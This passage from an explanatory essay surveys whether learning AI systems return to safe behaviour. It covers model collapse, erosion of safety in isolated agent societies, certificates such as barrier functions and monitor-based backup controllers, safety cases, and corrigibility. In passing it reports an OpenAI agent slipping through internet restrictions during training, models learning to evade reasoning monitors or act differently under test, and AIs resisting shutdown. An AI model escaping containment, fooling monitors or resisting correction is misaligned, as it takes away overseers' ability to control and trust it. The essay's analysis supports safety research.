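If drivers avoid the roads where a traffic app predicts congestion, a high prediction lowers actual congestion, and full retraining overshoots by more each time. Smaller updates fix this. If a prediction fulfils itself, as the bank's does, and the data move further than the model did, every update goes in the wrong direction and smaller steps only delay the divergence. This fits a result in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) that repeated gradient descent can fail to converge at or above the threshold, whatever step sizes are used.

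There may also be no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that data often respond to a model in jumps, because people act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose a school tutors a class only if the model predicts that at least half the pupils will fail, and that tutoring lowers the failure rate from 70% to 30%. If the model predicts 30%, the school provides no tutoring and 70% fail. The retrained model then predicts 70%, so the school provides tutoring and 30% fail. No prediction can come true, and full retraining alternates between 30% and 70% for ever.

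Small updates do better here. The prediction rises when it is below 50% and falls when it is above, so it eventually stays near 50%, and the school tutors about half the time. Each prediction is still wrong by about 20 percentage points, but the predictions are right on average. More generally, a learner can keep its regret low however sensitive the data are, but the model may still not settle and the data may still be poor.

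Several predictors can destabilise one another even if each would be stable alone. Suppose n companies predict the same quantity, and raising any one company's prediction by 1 lowers the actual outcome by 0.5. If each company then moves its prediction a fraction η of the way towards the latest outcome, their average prediction converges only if η(1 + 0.5n) is below 2. This means η must be below about 1.33 for one company and below about 0.33 for ten.

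Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu studied this kind of competition in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022). They proved that learners that update slowly enough reach a stable and optimal outcome in some settings, while those that update too fast can become unstable and eventually chaotic, like the drivers choosing between two roads. A convergence proof for one company's retraining may therefore stop applying when a competitor enters the market.

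### Models trained on their own output

Generative models create a more direct loop, because text and images from one generation of models end up in the training data of the next. Researchers call the resulting decline in quality *model collapse*. How bad it gets depends on whether new data replace the old data or are added to them.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In their set-up, the first model learns from real examples, and every later one learns from the previous model's predictions plus fresh random noise. If each generation trains only on the newest data, it inherits the previous model's coefficients and adds a random error of its own, so the expected squared error after n generations is n times that of a single fit.

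If each generation keeps all earlier data, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total, so its random error enters divided by n. The squared errors then add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. For a single-fit error of 0.1, the totals are:

| Generation | Replacing old data | Accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.163 |

They saw the same contrast when they trained language models and image generators.

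Accumulating data limits drift but does not correct it. Nothing in the calculation moves the coefficients back towards their true values, and a fiftieth of the error from a faulty batch in generation 50 remains permanently. The training set also keeps growing, so generation 100 trains on 100 times as much data as the first.

Bertrand and colleagues proved a form of recovery in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (2023). Let λ be the number of generated examples per real one in each round. If retraining starts close enough to the best model in its class, it converges to that model provided that

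λ(1 + Ld/α) < 1/2.

Here d is the distance between the best model's output and the real data, α is the curvature of the training objective near that model, and L measures how strongly the curvature depends on the data. If the best model matches the real data exactly, d is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, so real data must make up more than two-thirds of the training data. If the best model in the class fits less well, the required share of real data is larger.

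The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When a model only estimates an average and sampling error is negligible, a 10% share of real data removes 10% of the old error each round, and any positive share eventually removes it all. When data accumulate, only 1% are real by generation 100, which badly violates the condition, but the error still stays bounded.

Later papers use the word "collapse" in different senses. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a regression model. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model can stop improving with more data without getting worse in every generation. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of the term in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), and argued that the most alarming predictions rest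 on unrealistic assumptions, such as discarding all the real data.

These theorems concern statistical error. A model could keep reproducing its data accurately while the data became more flattering, so safety needs a separate argument.

### Must safety erode in an isolated society of agents?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that no society of AI agents can keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it was at the start. They represent human safety standards as an ideal distribution of outputs, π*, and measure danger by the divergence of the agents' outputs from it. A society is isolated if its next state depends only on its present one, with no further information about π*.

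The paper derives from isolation that the agents' information about π* can never increase. This standard inequality is correct, but it allows the information to stay constant, as it would if the agents copied themselves exactly. Safety can also improve without new information. Suppose 10% of the agents' outputs are unsafe, and a filter they already have removes half of those before each round of training. If training reproduces the filtered data accurately, the unsafe share falls to 5.3% after one round and 2.7% after two.

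The theorem is about behaviour that becomes rare. Suppose some safe kind of output matters under π*, but the agents now produce it, or anything close to it, only about once in N samples. A training set of N samples then has about a 37% chance of containing none. The theorem assumes that whenever this happens, the behaviour's expected probability shrinks by a fixed proportion, apart from a small remainder. Wang and colleagues conclude that repeated absences tend to make the behaviour even rarer, which increases the divergence.

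This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't make erosion inevitable. The theorem assumes that important safe behaviour has already become rare, and doesn't prove that every isolated society reaches that stage. It also assumes that unseen behaviour fades. Finally, the result depends on measuring danger as divergence from π*. By that measure, a society that only ever said "hello" would count as very dangerous, even though it harmed nobody.

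The evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, consists of selected conversations. In one, agents elaborate on an invented religion called Crustafarianism instead of questioning it. In another, a user urges AIs to overthrow humanity, and an agent repeatedly posts the same irrelevant compliment. These cases show that agents can reinforce one another's mistakes, but not how often they do. Moltbook also isn't isolated, since a user can post prompts like the call to overthrow humanity.

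Wang and colleagues also ran two closed systems of agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, for 20 rounds. In one, an agent that writes questions and an agent that answers them trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, the agents talked and stored summaries in memory. Both systems became easier to trick into answering harmful requests and less accurate on a test of truthfulness. In the first system, the average harmfulness of answers to these attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Truthfulness fell faster in the second system.

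The decline is worrying, but the experiment can't show that isolation caused it, because the paper reports no comparison with the same agents receiving outside data or correction. Twenty rounds are also too few to show whether the decline continues or levels off. The initial score of 3.6 suggests that the agents had little resistance to this attack from the start.

The paper proposes remedies without testing them, including an outside verifier, injections of real-world data, and resets to an earlier checkpoint. Outside data would directly address the mechanism in the theorem. Suppose a training set of 10,000 examples includes 1,000 from outside, of which 1% show the rare safe behaviour. The chance that a round contains none of it falls from 37% to less than 0.01%, and the supply never runs out. But the outside examples have to concern the behaviour at risk. Encyclopaedia articles won't preserve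 an agent's refusals, and users' thumbs-up ratings can teach it to flatter.

Resetting to a stored checkpoint needs no outside information. If the checkpoint counts as part of the society's state, the society remains isolated by the paper's definition and can still return to its original level of safety any number of times. It loses some of what it has learned when it resets, so the real conflict may be between safety and unlimited change.

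### People and AI adapting to each other

Three papers from 2026 include people in the system's state. Each specifies equations for how people and AI affect each other and derives a long-run outcome from them, so it matters how much of that outcome was already assumed in the equations.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study how fast people adapt when social conditions suddenly change. Let V be a user's values, M the assistant's record of them, and E the values that would suit current conditions:

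V' = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

M' = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the user towards its record with strength α, experience pulls the user towards E with strength w, and the record moves towards the user at rate λ. In simulations of 1,000 user-assistant pairs, recovery from a shock took longer when α was larger.

Recovery is built into the model, because the term w(E − V) always pulls users towards the new norms. For any positive α, w and λ, the only resting point is V = M = E, which is asymptotically stable. The model adds an estimate of how fast recovery happens. With the paper's default values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, 6% of the initial gap remains after 120 steps if α = 0.1, and 37% if α = 0.5. With α = 0.5, raising λ to 0.5 reduces the remaining gap from 37% to about 5%, because the assistant no longer pulls users back towards an outdated record.

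In one simulation, Tomašev and colleagues describe strongly influenced users as trapped after an extreme shock. The run ended 120 steps after the shock, so it may instead show a slow recovery that hadn't finished. A permanent gap does appear if conditions keep changing. When E moves at a constant speed v, users trail it by v(α + λ)/(λw), which is 40v for α = 0.1 and 120v for α = 0.5.

The model also assumes that E is the right place to be. If norms changed in a way that eroded human rights, resistance would count in the model as a failure to adapt, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

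Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, ask what happens to people's skills. Let s be a person's skill and p the share of tasks they delegate to an AI whose skill is A, all between 0 and 1:

s' = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

p' = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]

Practice raises skill, and delegation lets it decay at a rate set by Δ. People delegate more whenever the AI's expected error is smaller than their own, and κ sets how fast they adjust.

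If p, the share of tasks delegated, is fixed, skill always settles at one level. If p adapts, the system has two attractors, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. A threshold curve separates the starting points that lead to each. With A = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the curve passes through s = 0.5 and p = 1/3. A person who starts with a skill of 0.5 therefore keeps learning if they initially delegate less than a third of their tasks, and eventually loses the skill if they delegate more.

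A better AI lowers the threshold. At A = 0.8, the curve is at or below p = 0.11 for the same person. Someone who starts by delegating 20% of their tasks therefore reaches full skill with the weaker AI but loses the skill with the stronger one, though the stronger AI may improve their work for longer first.

Huang and Vishnoi derive their main result from equations that contain no threshold, proving that one curve divides the whole range of starting states. They still assume that skill decays towards zero without practice, and that people choose by immediate performance without considering what they might forget. If people also learn from the AI's answers, the low-skill outcome moves above zero but doesn't disappear. They present the model as qualitative and haven't fitted it to real learners, although they explain how someone could.

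Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat alignment as something that needs maintenance. They give it a value τ between 0 and 1 and let it change according to

τ' = (1 − τ)T − τηG.

If T and G are constant, alignment settles at T/(T + ηG). Here T is the human effort that goes into steering and checking AI systems, G is the gap between what the systems can do and what people have the resources to verify, and η sets how strongly that gap causes drift. If ηG = 0.4, raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the final alignment from 20% to 56%. Without any oversight, alignment decays exponentially toward zero for as long as the gap remains.

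The model assumes this decay, because when T is zero its equation makes alignment fall exponentially, at a rate proportional to itself. Catalini and colleagues also assume that using AI to verify AI multiplies η by a large factor, because the two systems may share blind spots. Both assumptions could be true, but the model can't be evidence for them. They also can't hold for every system, since a model with frozen weights and no memory won't drift if its tasks and surroundings stay the same, however little anyone checks it. The equation applies only if some process changes the system or its circumstances, and finding the size of η would require measuring that process.

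## What weaker guarantees can be had, and what does each give up?

A designer who can't prove that a learning system always returns to its target can often prove something weaker, such as that the system stays near the target, avoids danger, or remains where an operator can still rescue it. The guarantee may also be limited to a fixed period or hold only with high probability. Engineers have such proofs for machines with a few variables and known equations, but nobody has one for the long-run behaviour of a large language model. Most proposals for advanced AI therefore rely on estimates or reasoned arguments.

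| Target | What it gives up | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate boundedness | Exact return | A function that falls whenever it is above some level |
| Invariant safe set | Convergence | A barrier function |
| Recoverability | Return without help | A backup action and the states from which it works |
| Probabilistic bound | Certainty | A risk score that never rises on average |
| Finite horizon | Unlimited time | A bound on every state reachable in T steps |

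### Staying near the target or out of danger

The leaky reactor controller had ultimate boundedness, which guarantees that a system eventually stays within some distance of its target, but that distance may be too large to be useful. For example, the toy assistant's bound of about 0.16 under weekly pushes would allow it to keep flattering about one in six mistaken users indefinitely.

With an invariant safe set, the designer proves that the system never leaves the set and that every state in it is acceptable, but not that the system approaches any target. The usual tool is a *barrier function*, which is positive at safe states, negative at unsafe ones, and changes in a way that keeps it from crossing zero.

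Suppose the reactor's temperature deviation x must never exceed 5. It obeys x' = ax + u + d, where u is the controller's heating or cooling. The designer knows only that a is between 0 and 1 and that the outside heat source d never exceeds 1 in size. Let h = 5 − x be the safety margin, and require

h' ≥ −h.

The margin can shrink at a rate no greater than its current size, so it shrinks more and more slowly as it approaches zero and never reaches it. When x is positive, the worst case is a = 1 and d = 1, which requires u ≤ 4 − 2x. At x = 1 the controller may heat by up to 2 units, and at x = 3 it must cool by at least 2.

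A simple filter can impose this limit on a controller that nobody understands. The filter passes on every command within the limit and replaces any other with the nearest command within it. The proof depends only on the limit, so the controller can keep learning without a new proof for each update. However, the proof doesn't show that the temperature will return to normal, and x could stay at 4.9 for ever.

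The proof also assumes that the equipment can carry out the filter's commands. At x = 5 the limit requires 6 units of cooling. If the cooler can supply only 4, x can keep rising even at full cooling once it is above 3. A reactor at 3.1 could then reach 5 in about 3 units of time. No harm has occurred at 3.1, but the controller can no longer guarantee preventing it, so the designer has to certify the smaller set x ≤ 3.

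### Recoverability and backup controllers

A system is *recoverable* if, from every state it may enter, some available sequence of actions leads back to a safe state whatever permitted disturbances occur. To find the recoverable states, the designer starts with the set of safe states and repeatedly adds every state from which one action is sure to lead into the set. With the weaker cooler, a reactor at 2.9 is recoverable, since full cooling brings x back to zero in at most 3.4 units of time.

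Unlike asymptotic stability, recoverability doesn't guarantee that the system will return by itself. It also fails if help comes too late or if restoring the backup doesn't undo everything that matters. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o's earlier weights, but doing so didn't withdraw the flattering answers people had already received.

Engineers use recoverability to run controllers they can't verify. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, an advanced controller operates the machine while a monitor tracks its state. If the machine nears the edge of the region from which a simple, verified controller can recover it, the monitor switches to that controller.

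In the reactor, the simple controller applies full cooling, which works below x = 3. Suppose the monitor checks the temperature every 0.05 time units and the learned controller can also heat by up to 4. At worst, x can rise from 2.6 to 2.99 between two checks, so the monitor has to take over at 2.6. Below that level, the learned controller can do anything. This reduces performance, because the monitor will sometimes interrupt the learned controller when nothing would have gone wrong.

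A language model has no obvious equivalent. The monitor needs a measurable boundary between states that the backup can handle and those it can't, and nobody knows how to draw one for conversations. The model also lacks a simple backup that is safe in every situation. Stopping comes closest. It works well for a chatbot that hasn't yet answered, but less well for an agent that has deleted half of a database without first copying it, and it can't retract a secret that the agent has already sent.

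### Why a risk bound can last for ever

Suppose a risk score starts at 1 and is never negative, and that at every step its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is no higher than its present value. Mathematicians call such a score a *supermartingale*. The probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%.

The proof freezes the score the first time it reaches 1,000 or more. The frozen score still doesn't rise on average, so its expected value after n steps is at most 1. If p is the probability that the score has reached 1,000 by then, those cases contribute at least 1,000p to the expected value and the other cases contribute at least 0, so 1,000p ≤ 1 and p is at most 1/1,000. This bound doesn't depend on n, so it holds for any number of steps and over unlimited time.

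A gambler who starts with £1 and repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin comes close to the limit, with a one in 1,024 chance of reaching £1,024. Playing for longer doesn't raise that chance, because almost every player is soon bankrupt.

To use this result as a certificate, a designer looks for a score, computed from the state, that is at most 1 at the start, at least 1,000 in every dangerous state, and never expected to rise. In the earlier example, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average factor is 0.85, so the deviation can serve as the score, and a deviation of 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 1. Raising the deviation to the power 1.6 lowers this bound to 0.063%, and the average factor for this new score, about 0.995, is still below 1.

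Both bounds require a model that gives the probabilities of the next step from every state. If the factor 1.5 actually occurs 80% of the time, the deviation is certain to reach 1 eventually. A certificate for a deployed assistant would need similar probabilities for what users will ask and how the next update will change its weights.

### When time has to be limited

A risk score can't stay level in many noisy systems. If new noise arrives every week, a system at its target can only move away from it, so a score that is lowest at the target must rise. Suppose the score rises by at most c per step on average. The same freezing argument shows that the probability of the score reaching 1,000 within n steps is at most (1 + cn)/1,000. For c = 0.01, this bound is 1.1% after 1,000 steps, but after 100,000 steps it exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability.

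That is often due to the system, not just a weak proof, because a fixed weekly chance of failure makes failure certain eventually. A finite-horizon guarantee, which promises a property only for T steps, may then be the most anyone can offer. The designer can get such a guarantee without probabilities by computing a region that contains every state reachable after one step, then after two, and so on up to T. Small overestimates can accumulate, so the region may become too large to be useful long before the system becomes unsafe.

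A guarantee for a fixed period also can't always be renewed. The toy assistant's 30-week guarantee under pushes of 0.10 can't be, because after 30 weeks the share is just under 0.7 and will fall below one half within five more weeks. A series of 30-week guarantees adds up to a permanent one only if every period ends in a state from which the next guarantee can begin.

### Counting how often a system returns

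A designer may have a good simulator but no certificate. For such cases, Peter Menck and colleagues proposed *basin stability* in 2013, the probability that a system returns to its attractor after a disturbance drawn at random from a chosen distribution. It can include large disturbances, unlike the usual linear test, which covers only tiny ones near the resting point.

The researcher estimates it by applying random disturbances and counting how often the system returns. If it returns in 950 of 1,000 independent trials, the estimate is 95% with a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of variables, although each simulation of a large system takes longer. If the system returned in all of 3,000 trials, the failure rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, as with the 3,000 clean tests discussed earlier.

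Basin stability depends on which disturbances researchers choose. If the disturbances lower the toy assistant's share from 1 by a random amount between 0 and 0.5, the basin stability is 100%. If the amount is between 0 and 1, it is 50% for the same assistant. The bound from 3,000 successes also applies only to the chosen disturbances, and an attacker would look for ones that the sample left out. Researchers must also simulate for long enough to tell a slow return from no return.

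*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a system changing the distribution it operates in. The paper concludes that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. (A car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of a clean record, and at 95% confidence the record shows only that the rate is below about three per million miles.) But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the old record would then no longer apply.

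### How computers find certificates

Barrier and Lyapunov functions are hard to guess for a machine with a neural controller, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the function. They sample states, penalise the network wherever it breaks a required condition, and pass the trained network to a verifier. The verifier proves that the conditions hold throughout the region or looks for a state where they fail. If it finds one, the researchers add it to the training data and repeat the process.

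The verifier covers infinitely many states by working with intervals. In the toy assistant, the function V = 1 − x must fall, which requires x(1 − x)(2x − 1) to be positive. When x is between 0.51 and 0.99, the three factors are at least 0.51, 0.01 and 0.02. Their product is therefore at least 0.0001, so one calculation shows that V falls throughout the interval. The product's true minimum is about 0.005. If the verifier splits the interval at 0.75 and bounds each part separately, its lower bound rises to 0.0025.

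The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Splitting each variable's range into ten pieces makes 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for 12, which would take about 12 days to check at a million boxes per second. Good verifiers save time by splitting only the boxes where the check is still inconclusive.

In 2021 Hongkai Dai and colleagues used this kind of search to certify neural controllers for an inverted pendulum and for simulated quadrotors moving in two and three dimensions. The three-dimensional quadrotor has 12 variables: three positions, three angles and their rates of change. In 2025 Haoyu Li and colleagues reported running checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than a standard solver. These controllers are tiny compared with a language model. Each certificate applies only to one set of weights, so further training requires another check.

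The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is funding this approach. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for one of ARIA's programmes, Ammann writes that an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She favours trained certificates because a small, trusted program can check them much more easily than they can be found. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a University of Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates.

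### Improving the odds without a proof

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, named three obstacles to proving that an advanced AI would be friendly. The mathematics would need major advances in several fields, someone would have to define friendliness mathematically, and a proof that depended on the physical world would need a formal description of that world. Instead of seeking a proof, they proposed to make friendly AI "significantly more likely than not".

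Their nine methods include teaching an AI ethics through rich interaction, giving it a stable hierarchy of goals, and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow and closely supervised. The last fits control theory, because slower change gives people more time to correct each error before it grows. Another method, a supportive community of AIs, would help less if its members shared blind spots. They also recommend developing advanced AI sooner, before better infrastructure lets people with little concern for ethics rush ahead, although this could leave less time for safety research.

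The proposal includes no way to measure how much any method improves the chance of a good outcome. A 70% chance would arguably meet the standard, but it would leave a 30% chance of a bad outcome. Without measurements, nobody could tell whether the nine methods together had raised the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 70% or only to 11%.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard discusses the difficulty of proving ethical properties and proposes estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible. His framework includes an AI that models itself as well as its surroundings. He also wants the AI to learn human values statistically, since he thinks people can't express them adequately as rules.

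An estimate can cover cases for which no proof exists, but minimising an estimate biases it downward. Suppose developers compare 100 designs, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and each estimate has a standard error of three percentage points. The best-looking design will typically have an estimated rate of about 2.5% by luck. Retesting that design on fresh cases would correct the bias. Repeated selection needs an error budget like the one for rewrites. Fresh cases also won't help if they omit the situations that cause failure.

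### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring quantitative guarantees back. They define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what the designers don't know.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

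The filtered reactor is a very small example. Its equation, with the limits on a and d, is the world model, "x never exceeds 5" is the specification, and the barrier calculation serves as the verifier. The certificate can be weaker than a proof of complete safety. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as computing power increases.

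They argue that testing alone isn't enough, since testers can miss serious faults and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper engineering theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows the value of theory, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, might look for weaknesses in the way it is inspected.

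The world model is the hardest part. The definition requires it to cover every potential future effect relevant to safety, so Goertzel and Pitt's objection about describing the physical world applies here too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research priority but says that formal world models are still hard to build.

Dalrymple and colleagues address part of this by allowing the model to overestimate what could happen. The reactor's designer didn't need to know a, only that it was at most 1. But for an AI that talks to people, a cautious model may have to include the possibility that almost any sentence could lead some reader to do harm. The verifier would then reject nearly everything. With a less cautious model, it would approve more, but the proof would no longer cover all the ways people might react.

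The Singapore document describes a narrower option: extracting what a model has learned and turning it into verified code. It gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket-steering method they had discovered, but not the method by which they recognise their mother. Extraction works best for skills that someone can write down, and the other skills stay in the unverified network.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, launched with Dalrymple as its director, set out to demonstrate a more general version, in which powerful AI would act in critical settings only through "gatekeepers" that checked its proposals. Dalrymple cancelled the part that would have paid a dedicated team to train AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary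 skills anyway.

Ammann, the director in 2026, writes that £18 million moved from training models to mathematical tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £59 million programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on tools that let AI agents write software and proofs together, starting with cybersecurity. One project Dalrymple had in mind was a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

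This change makes the mathematics much easier, because a firewall is a fixed piece of software with a fairly clear job and can be proved correct without a model of human society. But the guarantee now covers only what the AI produces, not the AI itself, so a dishonest system could write a correct firewall and still deceive its users elsewhere. Ammann points out that people must also check the specification carefully, because a proof of the wrong requirement gives no protection.

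Dalrymple has become pessimistic. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying that the science needed to make advanced systems reliable is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He called controlling and limiting the damage "the next best thing".

### Safety cases

Developers have started to adopt a looser standard, the *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines this as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly describes a defensible argument that a system is *acceptably* safe to deploy in a given context.

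OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation should amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. The company doubts that its arguments can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation, because new abilities emerge in complicated ways as models improve.

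The argument has to cover training that doesn't reward bad behaviour, containment of the model, and live monitoring. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read that reasoning. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, where users and their requests would become part of the system.

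The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜 describes how OpenAI would review the argument. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the argument, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

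The last rule shows how a safety case differs from a proof. A new discovery can't make a valid proof invalid, though it can show that one of the proof's assumptions is false in practice. A safety case combines test results, expert judgement and sometimes proofs, and new evidence can weaken any part of it. It can also address whether a proof's assumptions hold in the real system, which the proof leaves open. Suppose a theorem shows that a sandbox blocks all internet traffic if its filters work as specified. The safety case would have to give reasons to believe that they do. This assumption can fail. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot.

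OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to the public. The company says frontier training should have no live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. It relies on several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses.

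How much the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. If both miss the same actions, the second adds nothing. Two monitors built from similar language models could easily share blind spots, so a good safety case would measure how often both miss the same action.

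Outside reactions to the September guidelines were cautiously positive. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully implementing them would be far better than current practice but might not be enough. The people who want to train the model also choose much of the evidence and, through their managers, approve the run. The dissenting report and the vetoes reduce this conflict of interest, but outsiders would need access to the evidence to judge how well they work.

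A later proposal would limit which systems developers build. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before their models passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

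The proposed thresholds would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The reactor's monitor could switch at 2.6 because it had a reliable thermometer and a known danger level. Regulators would need a similarly reliable measure and a known danger level before they could enforce a threshold.

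## Does an aligned system return to alignment after a disturbance?

In published experiments, language models that lost their aligned behaviour regained it only when their trainers supplied corrective data or restored earlier weights. The claim that more advanced systems would correct themselves rests on an argument about what a cooperative AI would want for its successors.

### Christiano's ravine

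Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) calls an AI corrigible if it helps its overseers find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Christiano argues that most agents, when helping to design a successor, would want it to share their own preferences. If those are a distorted copy of the overseer's, the successor inherits the distortion. A corrigible agent instead wants the successor to share the overseer's preferences. It may know them only roughly, but it can tell that the overseer would want that rough version improved.

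Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so designers only need to get close enough to human values that the AI helps with the rest. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam.

In the earlier calculation of goal drift through rewriting, this means that each redesign shrinks the error it inherits. When each rewrite removed a tenth of the existing error, the total settled at about 0.1. But suppose the AI stops helping to reduce the error once it passes 0.3. One bad redesign that removes the usual tenth but adds 0.25 would take the error from 0.1 to 0.34, and nothing would bring it back down. Christiano makes the same exception for drift large enough to disrupt corrigibility.

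He thinks the basin is broad because corrigibility requires only easy predictions. An AI that follows its overseer's short-term wishes doesn't need an accurate model of human values to know that people want a robot to stop when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them. An AI that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values is much more fragile, because a slight difference in values could turn the two into adversaries.

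Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal". He accepts that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the ravine, so designers have to find a kind of AI whose likely successors all stay inside. He also grants that if an AI learns corrigibility from training, its corrigibility can fail wherever the learning does. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky worried that an AI might seem corrigible while less intelligent than humans and behave in extreme ways once it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons and would not be a principle it re-examines.

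Max Harms has since proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist shutdown. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, has followed.

### Dearnaley's version

Roger Dearnaley argues in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* that designers may not even have to build in this disposition. He starts from *value learning*, a design in which the AI treats human values as unknown and keeps improving its estimate of them. Dearnaley thinks a sufficiently capable AI with roughly good goals would adopt value learning by itself, because it would accept four propositions:

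- Fallible humans made its goals, so the goals could be wrong.
- Those humans would want its goals to match theirs.
- The makers' intention is the correct specification for a constructed object, so any mismatch is a fault.
- If its wishes conflict with people's wishes, people's come first.

An agent that judges a change of goals by its current goals will always reject the change. Dearnaley answers that if the current goals may be wrong, the agent can't rely on them to judge whether they should be replaced. This argument will persuade an AI that already puts people's wishes first. Another AI could agree that its makers intended it to have different goals and not care, much as people know that evolution favours having many children and still use contraception.

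For evidence, Dearnaley asked GPT-4 whether humans would want an AI with the wrong goals to correct those goals. GPT-4 answered yes and listed ways to keep AI aligned, which suggested to him that it was already inside the basin. The answer is good evidence that GPT-4 had learned what people want, as a model trained on so much human writing should, but weak evidence that it would act on that knowledge.

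His follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, separates the two. The AI has to be willing to change its goals and remain willing after many changes. It has to care what people want, which Dearnaley says requires approximate alignment from the start. Finally, the changes have to make net progress towards alignment without taking the AI out of the basin. This last requirement nearly assumes the conclusion, since a system that keeps approaching alignment and never leaves the basin is one that converges. It is also demanding, because Dearnaley considers the work a large research project that the AI must be able to contribute to.

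### Is there a basin around human values?

Even a perfectly corrigible AI would only bring a system back to what its overseers want. Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) points out that overseers can be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or try new experiences and self-modifications without enough caution. For the overseers and the AI to end up somewhere good, there would also have to be a basin of attraction around the overseers' *true* values, if such values exist.

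Dai adds that if this second basin exists, it would also help AIs that try to learn human values directly. Corrigibility would then lose much of the advantage Christiano claimed for it.

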